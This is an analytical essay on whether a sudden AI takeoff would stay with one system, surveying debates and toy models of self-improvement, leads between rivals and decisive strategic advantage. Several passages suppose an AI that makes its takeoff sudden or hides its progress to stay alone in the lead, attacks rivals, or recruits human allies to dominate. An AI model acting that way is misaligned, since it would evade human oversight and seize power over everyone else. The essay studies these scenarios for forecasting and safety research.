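# Whether a discontinuous AI takeoff would be local and self-reinforcing

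## The argument and its premises

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Some writers expect a sudden jump, while others expect a climb that may be quick but goes through every stage on the way. They also disagree about whether one system would make the transition far ahead of everyone else or many systems, firms and countries would move up together.

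A user of the online forum LessWrong, steven0461, proposed that an incentive connects the two disagreements. If sudden takeoffs tend to stay with one system and gradual ones tend to spread, the first system able to start a takeoff has a reason to make it sudden, so that it keeps the benefits to itself. Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, but earlier technologies such as the steam engine had no interests that could shape their development. A jump may therefore be more likely with AI than one would expect from the historical record.

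steven0461 made the proposal in one paragraph of a two-paragraph comment, offered as thinking out loud, and ended by asking where others had discussed the points in depth. In the other paragraph, steven0461 wondered whether a small burst of self-improvement might simply be the start of a large one. The comment contains no model or data. Testing the argument requires supplying several unstated steps and defining some terms that people in the debate use in conflicting ways.

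### What the words mean

Self-improvement means that an AI raises its own abilities or builds a more capable successor. It is the usual explanation of how a takeoff would happen, though not the only one.

In a local takeoff, one system, or a closely related set of systems with shared goals, pulls far ahead of everyone else. A thousand copies of one model working towards the same end would count as a single party. In a global takeoff, many systems, firms and countries advance together. A global takeoff can also be fast. The economist Robin Hanson, who expects AI progress to be widely spread, accepts that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's. In a remark quoted in Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, he asks how fast one AI system would grow relative to the rest of the world.

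A system that pulled far enough ahead might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chose to. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that what counts as such a lead depends on the holder's situation, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder might have to be safe from every existing or future attack. A local takeoff could stop well short of giving a system this advantage.

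A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that the jump equals. This definition only makes sense if the measure has a history, so AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) treats the moment when a measure first rises above zero separately.

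### A jump and a fast climb

Suppose the best AI system today scores 100 on some test. In one scenario, the top score rises by 10 points a year, except for a single jump three and a half years in, when a developer switches on a system that beats the previous best by 200 points. In another, the top score rises by 16 points in the first year, and the yearly gain doubles every year after that.

| Time from today | Score with a jump | Score with a fast but continuous rise |
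|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 year | 110 | 116 |
| 2 years | 120 | 148 |
| 3 years | 130 | 212 |
| 3½ years | 135, then 335 | 265 |
| 4 years | 340 | 340 |

Both worlds reach 340 in four years, so neither takeoff is faster overall. In the discontinuous world, the 200-point jump equals 20 years of progress at the earlier pace. In the continuous world, if developers release a new system every month, the biggest step between releases is about 14 points, and anyone who had noticed the yearly doubling could have predicted it. A developer one month behind the leader trails by about 14 points at the end of the continuous climb, but by about 200 points right after the jump, and may stay that far behind until it works out what the leader did.

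However, whether progress appears discontinuous depends heavily on which trend one extrapolates. An observer who drew a straight line through the first year of the continuous curve would have forecast a score of 164 after four years. The true score is 176 points higher, which is eleven years of progress at the first year's pace. The observer would report a large discontinuity, even though progress had only accelerated.

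CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, makes the same distinction in its textbook, which says that a fast takeoff could follow a predictable pattern and a slow one could contain a surprise breakthrough. Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives a real example of quick progress without a leap: generative adversarial networks, a type of AI that produces images. In 2014 they generated poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. Barnett attributes this to a series of papers that each made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power, and he sees no point at which any one project leapt far ahead.

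"Discontinuous" here means far from the trend. In mathematics, it means that a curve breaks at some point, with no values in between. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that even a hard takeoff, the most abrupt kind anyone describes, would fit a continuous function. The record-breaking system in the invented example presumably climbed through the scores between 135 and 335 over days or weeks of training, so a fine enough plot would show a very steep slope where the table shows a break.

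Katja Grace of AI Impacts uses "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than a previous system. In a remark quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, she sets aside jumps within the training of a single system because they matter only if they leave the new system discontinuously better than the old one. Self-improvement blurs this distinction somewhat. If a system secretly rewrote itself fifty times in a week, improving modestly each time, outsiders would see a single leap. Their view seems to be the relevant one for steven0461's argument, since rivals can only copy or resist the steps they know about.

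Some writers put locality into the definition of a sudden takeoff. *AI Takeoff*, an archived entry from LessWrong's wiki, defines a hard takeoff as an abrupt and local increase in capability. In Issawiki's comparison, a discontinuity means that one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than everyone else in the world combined. Barnett explains a continuous takeoff as one in which no single project suddenly pulls ahead of the others. On these definitions, sudden takeoffs are trivially local, which doesn't help a system decide what to do. The incentive argument has content only if "sudden" means a departure from trend and leaves open who ends up ahead.

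### The premises

With the terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. Sudden takeoffs tend to be local, and gradual takeoffs tend to be global.
2. The first system able to start a takeoff gains from a local one.
3. That system is willing to improve itself.
4. It can choose how the takeoff goes, and it does so before others act.
5. Earlier technologies had no comparable chooser.

Conclusion: a discontinuity is likelier for AI than the history of technology suggests.

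The comment makes only part of this argument explicit. It assumes the link between suddenness and locality in an "if" clause, and briefly mentions the gain from a local takeoff and the contrast with earlier technologies. But steven0461 took for granted that the system would be willing to improve itself and would have enough control to shape the result. Both assumptions are easy to doubt. An AI that cares about its goals has to worry about whether its improved version will keep them, and an AI that depends on its developers for computing power may have little control over how fast anything happens.

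The argument also requires suddenness to cause locality, so that a system can make a takeoff local by making it sudden. A correlation between the two is not enough, because both might come from a common cause, such as a secret discovery that is hard to copy. In that case, a system with no such secret would gain nothing by hurrying, because its rivals would have the same ingredients and could make the same leap a week later. The causation might even run the other way, with dominance leading to the jump. A note in Issawiki's comparison suggests that a project that somehow got a decisive strategic advantage without a large lead in AI could probably bring about a discontinuity soon afterwards.

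That comparison also suggests why the link feels natural. It sorts five views of takeoff by whether they include a discontinuity and whether a single project ends up massively ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of hard takeoff, expects both. Hanson and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expect neither, and the comparison lists the engineer Eric Drexler the same way, with a question mark. Only the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects a single winner without a discontinuity. This pattern is weak evidence about how a real takeoff would go, because it describes what people believe and may partly reflect the definitions above.

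The first system able to start a takeoff can control it only if other people and systems have not already started one. If AI systems without this ability have been speeding up research in many firms for years, progress may already be fast by the time any system can choose the takeoff's shape. That system could then choose whether to depart from the trend, but it would have to speed up progress even further to produce a jump.

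It is also unclear who would be choosing. steven0461 wrote of an "agent" with particular goals, which most naturally means the AI itself but could also mean a company or government that owns the AI. If the agent is a company or government, the incentive looks more realistic in one way, since companies plainly want to stay ahead of competitors. But the contrast with earlier technologies becomes much harder to defend, because inventors and states have always had reasons to keep a lead and surprise their rivals. If these incentives produced jumps in the past, the historical record already includes them, and adding the incentive again for AI would count it twice. A defender of the argument could keep the contrast by saying that the technology itself is now choosing, or that the prize is so much larger than before that old motives would have new effects, but steven0461 did not say which.

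The argument concludes only that a large jump is more likely for AI than for other technologies, not that it is more likely than not. Suppose the chance of a large jump, judged from history alone, is 10 percent. This figure is invented, though AI Impacts does judge the base rate to be low. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that all five premises hold, that a jump would then have a 50 percent chance, and that the chance otherwise stays at 10 percent. The overall probability is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18 percent. Someone who thinks the premises probably don't all hold could therefore raise their estimate noticeably and still expect a gradual takeoff.

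### Two senses of "self-reinforcing"

The takeoff in this argument is self-reinforcing in an unusual sense. A system foresees that a sudden takeoff would leave it alone in the lead, wants that position, and so makes the takeoff sudden. Its gains in capability don't have to compound. A system with no talent for AI research would still fit the description if it copied itself overnight onto a huge stock of idle chips and was far more capable by morning.

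More often, people who call a takeoff self-reinforcing mean that each improvement speeds the next. Barnett quotes an early statement of this idea by the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. AI Impacts contrasts this with the present, when human brains are the main source of the intelligence that goes into improving things, and arguably nobody is improving the brains themselves by much. AI would let the most intelligent entities contribute directly to their own intelligence.

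Feedback of this kind does not require a motive or a single system. Issawiki tentatively reads Drexler as describing a large collection of AI services that improve one another, rather than a single agent that improves itself. Feedback also does not guarantee a jump. Barnett points out that economies have positive feedback too, and that exponential growth is common in them, so a feedback loop alone does not show that takeoff would be discontinuous. According to Issawiki, Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but a discontinuity is not. The fast but continuous curve in the table could easily come from a feedback loop in which each year's systems contribute twice as much to progress as the previous year's.

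Feedback affects how far the system can act on its incentive for a sudden takeoff. A system that can improve quickly through its own research depends less on outside engineers, suppliers and customers, any of whom might slow it down or pass on what they learn. If its research yields little, the system may be unable to produce a sudden takeoff, however strong its incentive.

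## Does a sudden takeoff stay with one system?

The argument's first premise is that sudden takeoffs tend to stay with one system and gradual ones tend to spread. Much of the debate about this premise goes back to 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson began arguing on a blog about how AI would take off. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. Both expected rapid growth but disagreed about whether most of it would occur in one AI.

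### Can AI systems share their gains?

Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", meaning that within weeks or even hours one AI would become far smarter than anything else around. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that checks both men's predictions against the fifteen or so years that followed, gives his reasons for expecting the gains to stay with that AI. The AI designs of 2008 differed so much that two of them could share almost nothing they had learned. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs with the same design would struggle to share what they learned. If each saw an apple for the first time and built further ideas on its own concept of an apple, their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. An AI could also change its own source code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code, so each improvement would stay with the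 AI that made it and help only that AI make the next one.

He also believed that progress depended mostly on better algorithms rather than more computing power. By his rough estimate, a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. An AI that needed so little hardware could become much more capable without buying anything or attracting attention.

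Hanson expected designs to converge. He argued that new technologies come in many styles at first and then settle on whatever works, after which firms find it much easier to use one another's improvements. Early in the debate he listed what determines how far the best competitor in a race outdoes the rest. One competitor can pull away if resources are unequal, if each win makes the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. Competitors stay closer together if they need inputs from each other, if information leaks, or if everyone works to shared standards. He thought the biggest innovations in history fitted this picture. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, whereas farming and industry left competitors much less unequal, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more.

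Hanson's list does not include speed. The closest item is crucial design choices, since a technology that depends on one big insight may jump when someone has that insight, and the jump may put that person's project far ahead. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added several more. One was how fast a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources, which would make speed matter in itself. He also thought competitors share less when they see themselves as racing for the Holy Grail than when they expect smooth returns. Expecting a jump could therefore make a takeoff more local even if no jump came.

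The essay about their predictions sides with Hanson on sharing. AI developers have largely settled on a single design, the transformer, so an improvement to it helps with speech, text and images alike. Engineers routinely take the representations that one network has learned and use them in another. They can even average the weights of two differently adapted image generators and get a sensible blend. The essay also sides with Hanson on hardware. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that usually marks the start of the deep-learning era, owed most to graphics chips, which let its authors train a much bigger network than they otherwise could have. A system that has to rent, buy or hack large numbers of chips will probably improve more slowly than one that only has to think, and people are more likely to notice it.

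This record shows that gains can spread from one AI system to another, but the systems' owners may prevent this. Researchers shared these advances largely by publishing papers and releasing trained models, and a company that expected a takeoff might do neither. The need for hardware doesn't prove Hanson right either, because expensive chips limit the field to firms that can afford them, and he lists unequal resources first among the reasons one competitor might pull away.

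### The length of a takeoff and the lag behind it

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom approached the question by asking how big a gap is likely to open between the leading project and the next one. Grace (2014) summarised his answer for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of its followers. A lead of that size would normally let the first project finish a week-long takeoff before the second had begun, but a ten-year takeoff would give the second project plenty of time to join in.

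In a simple model, a rival has the same chance of starting its own takeoff in any given month, however long it has already been trying. The lag between the leader's start and the rival's then follows an exponential distribution. If the mean lag is m, the probability that the leader finishes a takeoff of length T before the rival starts is exp(−T/m).

| Length of takeoff | Mean lag of 1 month | Mean lag of 4 months | Mean lag of 2 years |
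|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| 1 month | 37% | 78% | 96% |
| 4 months | 2% | 37% | 85% |
| 2 years | Almost 0% | 0.2% | 37% |

With a mean lag of four months, a week-long takeoff would very probably be over before anyone else started, and a two-year takeoff almost certainly would not, as the premise predicts. But the lag matters as much as the length of the takeoff. A four-month takeoff with a mean lag of two years is more likely to finish alone than a one-week takeoff with a mean lag of one month. The model also gives a week-long takeoff the same 94 percent chance of finishing alone whether it climbs smoothly through every level or jumps.

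With more rivals, the first would start sooner. If each of five independent rivals took four months on average to start, the first would start after 24 days on average, and the leader's chance of finishing a one-month takeoff alone would fall from 78 percent with one rival to 29 percent.

The four-month figure is only an illustration, and a realistic one would be hard to find. Two obvious measures are imperfect: how long rivals take to match the test scores of the best released model, and how long it takes for an equally good model to become free to download. Companies use their models internally before release, so the gap between releases may differ a lot from the gap between discoveries. Followers also catch up partly by studying what the leader has released, which they couldn't do if a takeoff happened in secret. Two models with equal scores may differ in their ability to improve AI, which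 matters most here. Finally, rare long leads don't show up in an average, and a takeoff may well begin with one, because whoever starts it has presumably found something that others haven't.

The model also classifies takeoffs as shared too readily. Bostrom pointed out that a second project could start before the first had finished and still end up far behind. Suppose a takeoff lasts 100 days and capability is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so that a system is twice as capable on day 50 as at the start and 100 times as capable on day 99. A rival follows the same path five days later. When the leader has doubled its capability, the rival has reached 1.8 times its own starting level. When the leader has reached 100 times, the rival has reached only about 17 times, so the leader is about six times as capable even though the rival has been taking off for 94 of those 99 days.

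In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that the length of the takeoff may not affect whether the first AI defeats its rival. In their simplest model, the first AI attacks as soon as it can, and the rival tries to prepare its defences in time. An attack means any action that would permanently disempower a rival without defences. The first AI wins if preparing the attack takes less time than the rival's lag and defence preparations combined. Both systems have to go through a takeoff first, but the model assumes that this takes them equally long, so it cancels out.

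If an attack takes 30 days to prepare on average, a defence takes 3 days and the lag is 15 days, the rival is typically ready 12 days before the attack, whether the takeoffs last a week or two years. With some random variation around these averages, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that the leader wins about 0.3 percent of the time. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes only 6 days to prepare, the leader wins almost every time.

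This result depends on the lag staying fixed throughout the takeoff. Over a two-year takeoff, the rival could steal the leader's methods, hire its staff or learn from its products, and end up 5 days behind instead of 15. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest that lags may be longer when capabilities grow in unpredictable jumps, because a long time might pass before a second AI made the same jump. A short takeoff therefore favours a single winner because rivals have little time to catch up, and a discontinuity may also mean they start further behind.

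### Gradual takeoffs with one winner

Takeoffs can also be local without being sudden. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times. He thought that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during or after the Industrial Revolution could probably have taken over the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best wooden warships of 1850 obsolete within about a decade. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

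The same lead can matter much more when growth is faster. If capability doubles every year, a system with a four-month lead is 1.26 times as capable as its nearest rival. If capability doubles every month, it is 16 times as capable. Growth is smooth in both cases, and whether one system gets far ahead depends on how many doublings fit into its lead.

However, Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 400 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals discover 100 a month, the rivals are four months behind. If research then speeds up twelvefold for everyone, the same 400 ideas amount to a lead of only ten days. If capability also doubles every month instead of every year, that ten-day lead makes the leader only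 1.26 times as capable as its rivals, the same as before. To keep its four-month lead, and so get the sixteenfold gap, the leader would need 4,800 ideas that its rivals lack.

A leading system could keep its lead if it relied only on its own discoveries and both it and its rivals kept their discoveries private. Kokotajlo compares this case to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The leader's advantage in ideas still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

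A gradual takeoff is therefore much more likely to have a single winner if the winner does most of its own research. In the discussion of her summary, Grace noted a related problem: until an AI contributes most of its own improvement, the rest of the world has to supply it, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as quickly. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up less than research, which would make ideas easier to hoard than in the past. He said he hadn't looked into these guesses in detail.

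The leader may be able to extend its lead without hoarding its AI. The research organisation RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that grows because its holder deploys its AI in the real world and reinvests the gains. If such a lead is possible, the trade that Hanson expected to spread the benefits of AI could instead help concentrate them.

### How large a lead has to be

A system 16 times as capable as its nearest rival might still be unable to dominate the world. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That is a little over 13 doublings, so if productivity rose in step with capability, a team with a four-month lead would have to double its capability about every nine days. Christiano considered such a jump conceivable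 but unlikely. He expected that a small group with a valuable technology would sell or lease it, because the technology is more useful at a larger scale, and that the rest of the world would then overtake the group.

One reader objected that the team wouldn't have to outproduce the whole world, because it might only have to overpower the main armies or steal wealth faster than other people created it. Christiano replied that this would require the AI to be better at theft than everyone else, and that governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it take theirs. Another reader pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered a large empire with a few hundred men. Others responded that those conquests depended heavily on European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Years later, Kokotajlo said that an AI could find local allies too. If he is right, the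 necessary lead could be much smaller than Christiano's figure, because the AI would be using other people's resources as well as its own.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) gives a reason to expect the threshold to be high. To be safe from its rivals, an AI has to predict what they will do, and many prediction problems become exponentially harder as the number of variables grows. If each extra variable doubles the work, 16 times the computing power lets the AI handle only four more variables. Takahashi concludes that a dominant system would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any other. But he allows that a system that got a temporary lead by luck might make it permanent if it used the lead before the others caught up.

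The United States had nuclear weapons several years before the Soviet Union but did not turn that lead into world domination. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that the gap between the two countries was too small to make the United States dominant. Wu adds that a leader needs time to turn a breakthrough into power, and that its rivals usually need less time to develop a way of resisting it. Rivals may also be working in secret, so that the leader doesn't know whom to attack. None of this rules out domination by a system thousands of times as capable as its rivals, but it is a reason not to assume that the first system to finish a takeoff will automatically win.

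### Jumps that spread

Several parties can also make a jump together, or nearly so, most simply if the method leaks. If a trained system fits on a portable drive, a thief gets all the progress in it at once, including any jump. Bostrom thought that even a rival that closely monitored the leader would need months to change its approach. One reader of Grace's summary asked why the rival couldn't run the leader's code. Another answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology had lost, or might have different computers that couldn't run the code without changes. These delays are probably shorter now that most developers use similar designs and chips.

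Several developers could make the same sudden jump without stealing from one another if the ingredients are already public. For example, a new generation of chips might let every large developer cross the same threshold in the same few months. The best test scores would rise well above their trend, but no developer would be far ahead of the others. Wu makes a similar point about scientific breakthroughs, which tend to rest on knowledge that many research teams share.

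A single model could also end up running everywhere. Training an advanced AI is likely to take far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training could run many copies. Most other organisations would find it cheaper to rent these than to train their own. Those that insisted on having their own model, perhaps for national security, would probably use the training method that had already worked. The world's AI systems might then be very similar to one another, whether the first one arrived suddenly or gradually.

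Whether this would be a local takeoff depends on what the copies are trying to do. Grace notes that a company might sell versions of its AI to many organisations and adapt each version to its buyer's goals. In one sense the company's AI would have taken over the world, but the copies would be acting for much of society. If the copies instead kept a shared goal of their own and worked together on it, they would form a single party, and the takeoff would be local even though it looked global. A system with such a goal could end up alone in the lead just because everyone wanted to use it. Similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. People are very similar to each other and still fight, and two identical AIs could come into conflict if each put its own user or survival first.

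### Suddenness or secrecy?

Secrecy may explain much of the connection between suddenness and locality. A company could make steady progress for two years without publishing anything, then release the result. Outsiders would see a jump, and the company would be far ahead of its rivals, even though its research never sped up. If it had published each advance along the way, there would have been neither a jump nor a lead. A company that made a sudden breakthrough but couldn't keep it secret would lose its lead once its rivals copied the method.

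Suddenness itself can help keep a takeoff within one system. A takeoff that lasts a week leaves less time for leaks than one that lasts two years, and rivals who get no warning can't prepare. Faster growth also widens the gap in capability that a given time lag produces. But people notice a jump more easily than a gradual rise, and a visible jump shows every competitor that the feat is possible. Bostrom thought that governments expecting an intelligence explosion might want to monitor the projects involved or take them over. They would struggle to do this in a week, but could probably do it in a year.

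Speed therefore helps a system stay ahead mainly when the takeoff is short compared with the time it can keep its methods secret. To stay alone in the lead, a system might do better to hide its progress than to hurry. The incentive that steven0461 described could then produce a discontinuity in the public record when the hidden progress came out, even if the system had improved gradually.

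## Can a small burst of self-improvement grow into a large one?

A system could take off before its rivals could react only if it went from modest to very strong self-improvement mostly on its own. Paul Christiano has argued that this change will probably be gradual. He expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, and he expects developers to use the mediocre AI as soon as it helps. A strong self-improver would then be competing with an industry that AI had already sped up.

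In the comment proposing the incentive argument, steven0461 also questioned this one. A small avalanche probably does come before a big one, steven0461 wrote, but it might just be the early part of the big one. If moderate self-improvement produces strong self-improvement, the moderate stage will exist, as Christiano says, but it may end before anyone can make much use of it.

Yudkowsky made a similar objection using the example of nuclear chain reactions. In a nuclear pile, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Yudkowsky pointed out that factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost the same but lead to very different results. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 leaves practically no neutrons, while a factor of 1.001 has multiplied them about 22,000 times. He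 said that an almost critical pile did exist before the first critical one in Chicago, but only an hour before. Christiano's argument depends on a gap of years, but nothing in it rules out a gap of days.

However, the comparison relies on short generations. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, so 10,000 of them pass almost at once. If each generation of AI took a month, a factor of 1.001 would take about 58 years to produce one doubling. To explode in the same way, AI would need a factor well above 1 or extremely short generations.

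In reply, Christiano asked why AIs doing AI research without human help would make almost no progress and then suddenly make a great deal. He expects AI to get steadily better at improving AI on its own, just as it does at other tasks. It would therefore be only slightly faster than human researchers when it first overtook them. At that point, people and AI would be contributing about equally, and progress would be about twice as fast as people could manage alone.

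By Christiano's rough estimate, human researchers double the efficiency of AI about once a year. He expects a doubling to take about six months once AI does most of the work, and later doublings to come faster and faster. He and Yudkowsky therefore both expect a runaway process and disagree mainly about how much AI will contribute before it starts. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He said he would expect one if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research for a long time, and then changed their minds when it was already very good.

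### How long each doubling takes

A simple model shows when a small burst would turn into a large one. Let S be the capability of AI software and R the total amount of research that anyone has ever done on it. Suppose that

S = R^r

where r is the returns to research, meaning the number of times S doubles when R doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research goes twice as fast when the software is twice as good.

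To double S, the researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the time required is multiplied by only half of that:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows the result if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | New research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | First four doublings, in months |
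|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 |

If r is 0.5, the AI still improves itself, but progress slows because the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the AI's ability to find them. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is 2, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and in the model infinitely many doublings occur within 20½ months. That can't happen, so eventually the software must reach a limit or something else must constrain its progress.

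steven0461's suspicion is correct in this model if r is above 1 when AI takes over the research. The large burst needs no new ingredient, and nothing separates it from the small one. But Christiano is also right that there is no jump. The curve passes through every level, and someone who measured the first two doublings carefully could predict the third. A jump would appear only much later. With r at 2, the sixteenth doubling takes about a day, so anyone who sees only monthly releases would see an enormous leap. By then, however, the software would already be about 33,000 times as capable as at the start.

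The model has a threshold, as Yudkowsky's pile does, but growth just above it looks much like growth just below it. After a six-month doubling, the next takes about 184 days if r is 0.99 and about 181 days if r is 1.01. Even if r is 1.2, the first four doublings take 6, 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months, a speed-up that people could easily attribute to bigger budgets or a run of good ideas.

### Bursts that die out

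At first, AI will do only part of the research. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a progression from coding assistants that speed up AI research a little, to systems that might help choose a model's settings, to nearly human-level AIs that do the vast majority of the work. While people still do much of the research, doubling the quality of the software won't double its pace. So the feedback can be too weak to sustain itself even if r is above 1, but it will get stronger as AI takes over more tasks.

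*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) measures this feedback with a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. To calculate it, Burtsev takes how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, multiplies this by the fraction of the benefit that survives testing, training and the rest of development, and divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles if the result is above 1, and its effect fades if the result is below 1.

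Suppose a discovery makes an AI 10 percent better at research, and each round of improvement leads to another half as large. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20 percentage points. If each round is 0.8 times as large as the last, the total is 50 points, and at 0.9 it is 100. At 1.1 the rounds grow from 10 to 11 to 12.1, and they keep growing unless something outside the feedback stops them.

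If the reproduction number rises slowly, developers should see several bursts that die out, each larger and longer than the one before, which would warn them of a runaway. But they would get this warning only if the number rose slowly compared with the time it takes to develop a new model. If a single new model raised it from 0.8 to 1.1, the last burst before the runaway would have died out at 50 points, and developers might well have found that reassuring.

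Warning signs would also be hard to interpret. Burtsev finds that a process just above the threshold may at first look like ordinary acceleration, because the extra growth starts near zero. Progress can also be fast below the threshold, since a company can speed up its research by buying more chips or hiring more people without changing the reproduction number. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson recommended that AI companies monitor the pace of software progress, test whether AI can do difficult research tasks alone, and use surveys and randomised trials to measure how much it helps their staff. On Burtsev's account, monitoring the pace of software progress would not be enough by itself.

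The time it takes to develop a successor also limits the speed of a runaway. In Burtsev's model, a company can't multiply a gain by more than the reproduction number in each cycle, however much research it does. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the gain grows by at most 44 percent a year. A runaway can also end by itself, because progress may get harder until the number falls back below 1. Burtsev adds that a major scientific advance could prolong the runaway by making more improvements possible.

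One of his results implies that trying to keep a takeoff local can stop it. Suppose two companies learn from each other, and each gain produces further gains 0.7 times as large inside the company that made it and 0.4 times as large in the other. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is enough to sustain runaway growth. If one of them cut itself off to keep its discoveries secret, its own reproduction number would be only 0.7, and its burst would die out.

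### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether r is above 1. They imagined an AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and asked whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips. They compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort, which they approximated by the number of human researchers in the field. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run the best systems at a given standard fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If software efficiency doubles more often than the number of researchers does, r is above 1.

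Eth and Davidson conclude that a small burst of self-improvement probably can grow into a large one. The first systems to automate AI research fully could then produce far more advanced ones within months, on the same hardware. They also expect a sharp initial speed-up, because a company could soon run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled the process in more detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, adding the size of the initial speed-up and how far software is from its ultimate limits. But their paper draws heavily on the same estimates as the earlier one, by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), so it is not independent evidence that r is high.

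Counting only researchers may also make r look too high, because AI companies have been buying chips as well as hiring people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading companies grow two- to threefold. Suppose software efficiency triples each year and the number of researchers doubles. If the efficiency gains come entirely from researchers, r is about 1.6. If half the gains come from experiments, and computing power for experiments grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, research effort grows about 2.6-fold a year and r is only about 1.2.

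Chips matter even more when a burst happens on fixed hardware. If half of research effort comes from experiments, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding experiments raises total effort by only 41 percent. The strength of the feedback is r times the share of research effort that grows with the software, or 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. This is well below 1, so the burst fades even though r is above 1.

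Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. If the number of useful experiments doubles whenever the software gets twice as good, both halves of the research effort double, and the feedback is above 1 again. Much of the disagreement about takeoff on fixed hardware is about whether this is true. Cunningham and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for large training runs and 1.5-fold for small ones. If new methods help mainly at large scale, small experiments may not reveal which ones work, and a company with no new chips may be unable to benefit fully from those it finds. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for missing computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

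Training also takes time. If each new model needs three months of training, improvements that depend on a new model can't arrive every two weeks. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. But a developer that uses a twofold gain to halve training time can't also use it to train a bigger model.

### The strength of the feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback as it is now, with people still doing much of the work. They multiplied three quantities: the return to research (r), the amount that a more capable AI adds to research effort, and the amount that more efficient algorithms add to the AI's capability. If the product is above 1, AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing.

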